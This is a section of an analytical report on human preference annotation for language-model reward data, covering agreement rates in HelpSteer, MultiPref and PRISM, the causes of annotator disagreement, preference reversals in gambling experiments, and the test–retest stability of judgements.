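Annotators reached a majority on factuality barely more often than on the question that asked for their personal impression (89.3% against 89.0%), even though factuality sounds like the most objective question on the list and had a strict rule. This may be because finding a factual error takes knowledge or time, and an annotator who misses the error will label the pair differently from one who finds it. In contrast, a cut-off sentence is obvious to anyone who reads to the end. Agreement seems to depend on whether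 annotators can see the answer on the page, not just on whether a correct answer exists.

REPA's rule also has a drawback, since both answers about Euro 2024 would be bad on factuality even though one of them gives the user the right winner. Nvidia's rule captures that difference, but each annotator has to decide how much each mistake matters. REPA's rule is easier to apply consistently because it ignores the difference, which users would care about.

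### What annotators say moved them

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also explained each choice in writing. Wang and colleagues took one explanation per pair, 6,618 in all, and used a language model to check which of 24 factors, from truthfulness to humour, each explanation discussed. Factors close to the five attributes, such as being informative or well written, came up in 90.1% of explanations. Stylistic factors, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive, came up in 5.9%, and sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs, in 1.4%.

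Wang and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, in which style and sycophancy influenced people's judgements, and conclude that their guidance directed annotators to substance. Alternatively, the annotators may have learned which reasons to write. They scored both responses on the same five attributes just before choosing, and each published example of a choice came with a model explanation. An annotator who liked the warmer response could easily have justified the choice by describing that response as clearer.

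Nvidia gave these annotators very little instruction on how to write their explanations, which counts against this alternative because nobody had given them a list of acceptable reasons. It gave much more instruction for HelpSteer3-Preference, where each explanation had to open with a set phrase and avoid vague statements and expressions such as "I think that". But people can work out what an employer wants to read without being given a list, particularly when reviewers check their work.

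The researchers' counting method also favours a high figure. "Well written" and "concise" are among the factors close to the attributes, so an annotator who simply enjoyed the prose of one response would still count towards the 90.1%. Each explanation came from an annotator whose choice matched the final label, which leaves out many of the people who saw the pair differently. The explanations would also miss influences that annotators didn't notice. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and if reading order caused some of that gap, they would not have known to mention it.

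HelpSteer3-Preference has direct evidence that guidelines affect what people write. Annotators who compared code received an extra instruction to check whether it had enough comments, and 38.0% of their explanations contained words about length or detail, against 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. The explanations were also much shorter than before, 215 characters on average against 483, and the share with words about correctness fell from 67.7% to 49.4%. It is unlikely that annotators had stopped caring about correctness to that degree. They had less space. (The earlier paper gives only 12.9% for the same keywords in the same collection, so the two must have counted in different ways, and neither figure is a good measure of how much correctness mattered.)

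Checking whether guidance also changed the choices requires looking at the choices themselves. For length, the HelpSteer2 ratings offer some support for Wang and colleagues. The correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness score was 0.08, down from 0.20 in the first HelpSteer, so these annotators did not favour longer answers much. But the responses had changed too, and length is only one of the things that can sway people. A similar check on friendliness or flattery would help interpret the 5.9% and the 1.4% more than further explanations would.

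Another result in HelpSteer2-Preference suggests that the explanations added little information beyond the choices themselves. A reward model trained to write an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained to name the better response without an explanation scored 90.0. This is weak evidence, because writing a good comparison is a harder task and the model may just have been bad at it. Still, one might have expected the explanations to help if they had described what decided each choice.

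On balance, the guidance clearly shaped how annotators justified themselves and probably shaped some of their choices. The 90.1% cannot show how many.

### Agreement and what users want

If a project told its annotators to choose the response with fewer words, they would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would not show which answers people find useful. Agreement produced by training shows that annotators can follow the guidelines, but a higher kappa is not evidence that the guidelines describe what users want.

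The HelpSteer rule for ties is a small version of this example. The two answers to the request for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for a career both give five ideas, are clear and have no factual errors. An annotator who finds them equally helpful must choose the shorter one, which is the numbered list. A hundred annotators who followed this reasoning would all give the same label, even though a worn-out reader would still prefer the longer answer. Without the rule, the annotators might have split evenly, which would have reflected users' preferences more accurately.

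Wang and colleagues call the agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference strong and credit it to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying judgements. These measures all bring the annotators' judgements closer to the guidelines or to one another, and none involves asking the person who wrote the prompt. The good results on RewardBench are some evidence from outside the project, but RewardBench's makers also set its standard. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of RewardBench's harder prompts.

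Agreement still matters because a model will struggle to learn a criterion from labels if annotators cannot apply it in the same way. Nvidia's researchers introduced multiple annotators for that reason. Labels cannot represent any standard, including the right one, unless annotators agree reasonably well.

A designer with a prescriptive aim may also reply that annotators should follow the guidelines, since the labels are meant to reflect the company's policy and not their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let other people see the chosen view and challenge it. For example, anyone can object to Nvidia's assumption that a user who writes in Chinese also reads English, because Nvidia wrote it down. Nobody can look up the assumptions that Anthropic's crowd workers made in 2022, although the data reflects those too.

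The reply is good if the designer claims only to be setting a policy. But Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* makes a stronger claim, presenting such datasets as a way to align models with human preferences. Supporting that claim would require showing the same pairs to users who have never seen the guidelines, ideally the people who wrote the prompts, and comparing their choices with the labels. A mismatch would not always count against the guidelines. Nvidia tells annotators to favour a response that corrects a false premise in the question, and it might well keep that rule even if many users preferred an answer that accepted their mistake.

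## Why annotators still disagree with one another

Detailed guidelines reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. Published datasets often store only one label or an average score, which hides the remaining disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets and tried to work out why annotators had disagreed.

### How often annotators disagree

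The first dataset is MultiPref, for which 189 people compared about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four people judging each pair. They could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. The second is Nvidia's HelpSteer2, with three to five people per pair. Its annotators had scored each response separately for helpfulness, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the disputed pairs that Nvidia had dropped, which brought the total to about 12,000 pairs.

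A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Suppose one annotator gives the two career answers 5 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 4. That pair diverges, but it would not if the first annotator had given 4 and 3. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

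A single dissenter is enough to put a pair in the 39%, and a dissenter is more likely when there are more annotators, so these pairs are not necessarily all controversial. If every annotator had a 10% chance of choosing the less popular response, whether from taste or carelessness, at least one would disagree with the others on 27% of pairs with three annotators and 34% with four.

Kappa avoids this problem by comparing two people at a time. In the weighted form that Nvidia uses, it was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Nvidia had reported 0.489 for the choices that HelpSteer2 annotators made directly. The 0.389 may be lower because it is based on differences between two scores, and each difference carries the uncertainty of both.

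Hiring experts does not remove the disagreement. Two crowd workers and two people screened as experts labelled each pair in MultiPref. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels (A, B or tie) on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowd workers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Jha attributes this 9.2% to the choice of whom to hire, but chance could account for it. If everyone, expert or not, picked the more popular response 65% of the time, the other one 20% and a tie 15%, two people would disagree on about half the pairs, as the experts did. Two groups that were each unanimous would name opposite winners on about 14% of pairs. This model is crude, because some pairs are much more contested than others, but the 9.2% alone is still not evidence that experts want something different.

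### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes. The table shows how common each cause was among diverging pairs. The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes.

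| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one response describes itself and the other acts like the program | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | Whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot, compared feature by feature or under a heading for each | 20% | 32% |
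| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other suggests ways | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Given the sum "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", one response calls it impossible and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
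| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a prompt which assumes that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | Asked for an algorithm in number theory, one response names a method that finds something else | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research showed that annotators favour longer answers on average, and Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

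Refusals were common only in MultiPref, which took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A project that leaves out such prompts, as several in the previous sections did, will see little disagreement about safety even if its annotators have very different views on it. The percentages also come from only 100 pairs per dataset, so the larger percentages could be off by nearly ten points in either direction. It is fairly certain that length is the most common cause, but the order of the other causes is uncertain.

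### What guidelines could settle

The four classes describe how the two responses differ, but a designer also needs to know what written guidelines could do about each cause of disagreement. The sorting below is this report's analysis of the list, not Zhang and colleagues'.

Checking the facts settles some disagreements. The garbled sum comes to 20, for example, so it is wrong to respond that it can't be evaluated. Guidelines can require annotators to check such things, and a project can give them more time or hire people who know the subject. But the facts don't settle how much an error matters. Zhang and colleagues note that people may perceive the impact of the same error differently, which is why Nvidia needed a rule for the two answers about Euro 2024.

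No fact about necklaces determines whether the answer should have 53 words or 356. A designer can end disagreements about length, format and refusals only by choosing a specific rule and telling everyone to follow it. HelpSteer2's annotators had a definition of verbosity and scored it separately, yet verbosity was a cause in 44% of the diverging pairs. The definition does not specify how many words the answer to a question about a gift should have, or how many helpfulness points to deduct if it is longer.

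A company can more easily justify imposing a single rule for refusals than for length. If a model recommends ways to hit a dog, someone other than the user gets hurt and the company is answerable for it, so it has good reason to set one policy. The length of a gift recommendation matters only to the person who reads it.

When a prompt is underspecified, only the user knows the missing information. The person who wrote the PostgreSQL prompt presumably knew whether they wanted a working imitation, but the annotators did not know and could not ask. Disagreements about complexity arise partly for the same reason, since the better explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends on how much physics the reader has learned. In that example, the user had only overheard the term, which strongly suggests they knew little physics. Guidelines could require annotators to prefer a response that asks what the user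 meant or covers both readings, but that would be another rule imposed on annotators, and it would not help when neither response does so. A more direct solution is to let people judge answers to their own prompts, as Arena does.

Guidelines cannot settle which "Jabberwocky" recipe is the better poem. Requiring rhyme or a minimum number of invented words would probably increase agreement, but annotators would then be agreeing about something other than the quality of the poem. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount an example from television research, in which a UCLA team seeking high agreement ended up with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For concepts that are hard to define, Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding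 and keeping the disagreement, as in descriptive annotation.

The causes of disagreement overlap, so adding up the table's percentages would not show how much disagreement each remedy could remove. For example, if one necklace answer is too long for some annotators and also contains a mistake that others missed, checking the facts may leave the annotators as divided as before.

### Whether most disagreement is personal preference

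Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections", not annotator error. They estimate that factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements. Standard reward models nevertheless treat disagreement as noise. In their experiments, these models often scored one response above the other by as wide a margin when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

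Their method could hardly have led to a different conclusion. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses. The list has no entry for an annotator who was tired, skipped half an answer or pressed the wrong button, and a later reader cannot tell from the pair that this happened. If an annotator had chosen the 356-word necklace answer by accident, the pair would probably have been recorded as a disagreement about verbosity.

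A visible difference between two responses may also be unrelated to the disagreement. Responses usually differ in length, even when annotators agree on which is better. Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement only in pairs with diverging preferences. If they had mixed in undisputed pairs without knowing which were which, they could have tested whether large differences in length are more common when annotators disagree.

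The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. Their agreement with one another was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The test was strict, since two readers had to assign exactly the same set of causes, but these values allow for different sets on up to four pairs in ten. The written explanations that Nvidia analysed for HelpSteer2 do not supply the annotators' reasons for disagreeing, because they leave out the dissenters. Disagreement caused by an underspecified prompt is also not a matter of taste, because two people with identical tastes can read the prompt differently.

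Other projects give the conclusion some support. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that annotators showed almost no agreement beyond chance about which of two pieces of creative writing was better. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, averaged 0.070. But for six of the seven annotators, overall choices matched fairly well with their own answers about at least one specific quality, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators had coherent but different priorities.

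Random clicking would not produce such a match, but an annotator who picked a winner on a whim and then favoured the same text on the other questions easily would. The match shows that the annotators were consistent within each comparison, but not that they apply the same taste from one comparison to the next.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses records of how annotators read the prompt and the two responses. Annotators tended to skip the last part of a response, but reading less was not associated with more disagreement. Disagreement was more common when they took longer paths through the text and went back over it. It therefore seems to reflect difficulty in deciding more than haste. Disagreement also need not reflect a conflict between firm preferences, since Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some annotators have no preference and choose a response only because the task requires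 it.

The best evidence for personal preference concerns length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated up to four responses to each of their own opening prompts. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants had stated their preferences before giving the ratings those preferences help to explain, so nobody had to guess them from the responses.

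Information about individual participants still did little to improve predictions of their choices. A general model put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order, and adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the general model with a better one raised it by 1.11 points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, which may be too few to learn anyone's tastes.

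Personal preference therefore causes some of the disagreement, but how much is unknown. Researchers could estimate this by asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again, because mistakes should usually disappear on a second reading, leaving the disagreements that come from settled preferences.

### Which features divide people, and where

Chen and colleagues also used PRISM to estimate how much weight each participant gave to twelve features of a response. The largest stable differences between people were in the weight on length, followed by refusal language, coherence, density of information and the use of lists. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would mark longer answers down, and the rest would mark them up by varying amounts.

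On these figures, most people prefer longer answers but differ in how strongly they prefer them. This may hold only for short answers. Half of the PRISM responses had 57 words or fewer, and someone who prefers 80 words to 40 may well prefer a 53-word answer to a 356-word one.

The weights also changed with the prompt. Response length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and refusal language counted less against a response on controversial topics. A rule about length that suited small talk could therefore be wrong for a conversation about abortion, even with the same annotators.

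Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, then used a language model to describe each difference. They then estimated how each difference changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. They left out most questions with one correct answer.

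The datasets often showed opposite preferences. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference found there. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Reddit users favoured slang and informal language (7 points) and jokes (3 points), while PRISM participants favoured a neutral, formal tone (9 points).

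These contrasts do not show that the annotators' tastes differ, because the people, the prompts and the instructions all changed at once. Anthropic asked its workers to judge harmlessness, whereas visitors to Arena were waiting for an answer to something they had typed. Each group might have judged more like the other if given the other's prompts and instructions. Whatever the cause, the conflict remains for anyone training one model on a mixture of these datasets.

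An average can also hide disagreement within a dataset. In Community Alignment, another of the seven, responses that depended on the user's preferences won about as often as those that gave a definite recommendation (a difference of 1 point). As with a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.50, this could mean that annotators were indifferent or that they were evenly split.

How the responses were generated also affects what annotators can disagree about. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, so these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. MultiPref is closer to PRISM because its responses came from six models. This may partly explain why style is prominent among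 the ten causes, and responses that took different moral positions might have produced a different ranking.

### How people and LLM judges differ

LLM judges also disagree with one another, and their disagreements are easier to analyse because researchers can ask them thousands of questions. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. In one comparison of two home workout plans, 19 judges split eight to eleven on which was better. All 19 rated the same plan as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insightfulness rated the other plan as more insightful.

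Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on attributes. People and models may often identify the same differences but weigh them differently. The gap is partly due to the method. Cao and colleagues selected cases on which models disagreed overall and counted a model's answer about an attribute only if it stayed the same when the responses swapped order, which removes many close calls.

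Agreement was much lower on some important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy. Guessing would give 50%. They agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness. Factuality was also one of the more disputed questions in the Russian REPA data.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) adapts the method of Movva and colleagues to compare human choices with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On general prompts, people and models chose the same response about 70% of the time. All three models favoured responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. GPT-5.1 and Claude penalised responses that fulfilled an inappropriate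 or harmful request by about six points more than people did.

The models may also agree with some groups of annotators more than others. Jha tested three smaller open models on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The models' preferences may be more similar to the crowd workers', or the crowd workers' labels may just be easier to predict.

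GPT-5.1 and Reddit users chose the same comment only about 30% of the time on the site's legal and academic advice. Wedgwood and colleagues report that users favoured short, informal comments on academic questions and self-help measures on legal ones, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal and more cautious comments. But chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and at 30% the model would have to prefer the less popular comment more than twice as often as the popular one.

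A very strong difference in taste could cause that, and so could a processing error that swapped the winning and losing comments. The error is worth checking for because Reddit users supposedly also gave high ratings to automated replies that point to outside resources, which would be surprising. Comments also collect votes over time from people who may never have compared the two. Until someone checks the labels, the 70% on general prompts is the safer guide to how far people and these models differ.

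## Why one annotator's judgement changes from one occasion to the next

An annotator who compares the same two answers again a few days later may choose the other one, and neither choice need be a mistake. If this happens often, some of the disagreement between annotators does not come from differences between them, because two people whose own choices vary will sometimes disagree with each other too.

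### Answers without a settled preference

Survey respondents also change their answers from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. This suggested that many of them had no stable opinion to report. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

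In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking in their heads. An annotator who always cares about both ease of reading and kindness may therefore choose differently depending on which comes to mind. After reading three rambling answers, the annotator may choose a numbered list of career ideas over a longer answer because the list is quick to read. On a day when work is going badly, the same annotator may choose the longer answer because it sounds kinder.

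A weak correlation between a person's judgements at different times could result from these cases, a genuine change of mind, or carelessness. Experiments in which researchers predicted which way people's judgements would change are better evidence.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to express the same preference in two ways. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

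In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at 12 such pairs, chose the bet they would rather play and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should not ask more for the riskier one. The table shows their responses to the six pairs that had no bet in common.

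| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer of two bets, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. They made the opposite reversal only 6% of the time after choosing the riskier bet. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they chose the safer bet. Indifference does not explain the reversals, since the students' average strength of preference was about 3.1 out of 4 whether or not they later reversed.

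Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether simple unreliability could explain the table. They assumed that each person has one true preference, applies it to both tasks and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. No combination of true preferences and error rates reproduces the results. The model comes closest when true preferences are evenly split, but the two kinds of reversal would then be equally common.

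Their explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. One participant said that the value of the riskier bet changed when it stood alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

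Playing for money and answering carefully reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real winnings. They went through every pair and every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last round counted. Eleven still made the predicted reversal at least once. The experimenter tried to talk these eleven out of it, if necessary by showing that they could buy the riskier bet at their own price, swap it for the safer one, sell that back for less, and keep repeating the cycle, losing points each time. Six gave way after a little persuasion and three after this demonstration, while two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

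People's choices also vary when the question stays the same. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a participant in a 1951 experiment who was offered the same gambles on up to 14 occasions. He always accepted when the prize was 16 cents, never accepted when it was 5 or 7 cents, and accepted only some of the time when it was between 7 and 16 cents. Loomes and Pogrebna therefore treat a preference as the probability of choosing one option over another.

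In one experiment, 101 people chose between a bet and a guaranteed sum of money, from £4 to £12, four times for each sum. A bet's value to a person was the sum at which that person took the bet about half the time. These values mostly matched the person's direct choices between two bets, and the few remaining reversals were small. When similar participants named a value directly, the usual reversals were strong. Choices seem to vary at random around a fairly orderly preference, whereas moving from choosing to pricing shifts the answer in a predictable direction.

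Preference projects, including HelpSteer2, ask annotators both to score responses and to choose between them. Bets are a distant analogy, since a language model's answers have no stated probability or prize. But the experiments with bets are a reason not to assume that an annotator would choose the response with the higher score.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. PRISM participants scored responses. The 100 PluriHarms annotators scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had dealt with, and called the two scores inconsistent if they were 15 or more points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

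Neither percentage measures how often people changed their minds. The PRISM search matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant may simply have liked one response better. A wider search found 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and this rate stayed between 54% and 55% however similar the prompts had to be. Instability should have become rarer as the prompts became identical. Most of these pairs are probably different answers to one prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart. (PRISM's opening prompts alone would give about 50,000 such pairs.)

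The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which make the same request in different words. In the other four, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, so different scores were appropriate. By that classification, in roughly 106 of the 240 inconsistencies people correctly rated the more harmful prompt higher.

The three equivalent pairs give clearer evidence, with 16.7% of the differences larger than 30 points. The share was 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one of which an annotator scored 100 and the other 0. It was 22.2% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, and 5.0% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

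Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to the wording. This is plausible for the reactor, where the average score was 79.6 for one version and 64.7 for the other. For the app, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so neither wording consistently sounded worse. Individuals' scores still changed a lot between versions, some rising and others falling, which looks more like uncertainty about a borderline case.

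For a closer look, the researchers took 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types:

- Non-attitude (25 cases, 57%): nothing in the exchange gives a basis for a preference. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- Constructed preference (14 cases, 32%): there are good reasons for both scores. A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.
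- Measurement artefact (4 cases, 9%): the scores suggest confusion or inattention. A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1.
- Genuine but not fully formed preference (1 case, 2%): a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85.

The 57% is a share of cases chosen for being inconsistent, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they did not examine consistent ratings.

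The types also depend on how the researchers read the content. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference somebody might have about it, so they put all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges in that category. But PRISM participants scored several answers to the same prompt, and a participant may have given the greeting 100 beside worse replies and 50 beside a friendlier one. Those scores would reflect a relative preference, though a careless participant could produce the same ones. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which makes general carelessness less likely but does not rule out ordinary lapses.

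The researchers also claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they used a different measure of consistency, without repeated ratings. For each annotator, they compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random selections of that person's scores. They then divided the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half and simulated majority votes by five people. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% is probably the two counts combined, since 28 of 150 prompts is about that share, while 17 is only 11%.

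On this measure, a person who scores every prompt about self-harm at 95 is more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried question from a request for methods. Scores near the top of a scale have little room to spread, which may partly explain why the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Any random half of the annotators would also flip some labels, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say whether 17 is a lot.

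In the same analysis, most annotators varied less within a theme than random selection would produce, so their scores did follow the content. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, which means a project could not find steadier annotators by screening for such traits.

### The same pairs judged again after three days

A person can also use a scale differently from day to day without changing their preference. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Thursday has lowered each score by 20 points but still prefers the first answer. Asking the person to compare the two answers again, instead of scoring each one, avoids this problem.

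*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, part of a study of whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and only one answer in each pair used these memories. They could judge either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or the two "about the same". Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

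| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people had asked the questions themselves, so they did not have to guess what the user wanted. The researchers had also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. For both reasons, 68% looks low. However, many participants may never have thought about how much an assistant should draw on their personal details, so they may have constructed a preference only when asked.

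With 75 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is larger still because only ten people supplied them. Stronger preferences were more stable, as expected, but chance alone could produce a gap this large in so small a sample, and 17 out of 29 is hard to distinguish from coin tossing.

How consistent annotators are can depend on what they are asked about a pair. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated response pairs on a five-point scale, apparently for how similar the two responses were. When they saw some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This test is more lenient than the one in the study of memories, where a one-point move, from "slightly better" to "about the same", probably counted as a change. Still, the result suggests that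 judgements change partly because annotators are asked which response is better, and not only because the annotators are unreliable.

### What 68% implies for agreement between people

Suppose a person has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it with probability $p$ each time, independently of what they chose before. They make the same choice twice if they pick the favourite both times or the other response both times:

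$$P(\text{same choice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the rate in the repeat test. Someone who repeats their choice 68% of the time would therefore pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. The same calculation gives a $p$ of about 0.85 for the "much better" judgements and 0.71 for the "slightly better" ones.

Suppose two people have identical tastes, with the same favourite in every pair, and the same $p$. They agree when both pick the favourite or both pick the other response, so the same formula applies and they too would agree on only 68% of pairs. Annotators who agree at that rate may therefore still have the same tastes. OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, as would people with identical tastes who each picked the favourite 84% of the time.

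Annotators agree less often when their tastes differ. Two people who each pick their own favourite 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs if they have the same favourite, and on 32% if they have opposite favourites. If they had opposite favourites on a quarter of the pairs and the same favourite on the rest, they would agree on 59% overall. A project that measured how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs could use the gap to estimate the share of pairs on which tastes differ.

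Measuring how consistently an annotator judges the same item need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

The derivation depends on several assumptions. Annotators who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes $p$ look too high, while actual changes in a person's needs over the three days make it look too low. The first judgements in the repeat test all favoured one response, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time, and this apparently counted as a change. If eight of the 24 changes were ties, excluding them would raise agreement to 76% and $p$ to 0.86. The test also involved no detailed guidelines,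 so the 68% may not apply to annotators who follow many pages of rules.

The assumption that $p$ is the same for every pair is the least realistic. Suppose instead that a person has a settled preference on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the other 64%. They would repeat themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 68% of pairs. Two people with identical tastes would still match each other as often as they match themselves, so the conclusion about agreement between people still holds. But whereas every label carries some information about what the person likes when $p$ is constant, the labels on the coin-toss pairs, which are most of them, carry no such information.

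Having the annotator judge each pair two or three times cannot distinguish these situations. With four judgements of each pair, the annotator would split two-two on 15% of pairs in the first situation and 24% in the second, but detecting that difference would take several hundred pairs.

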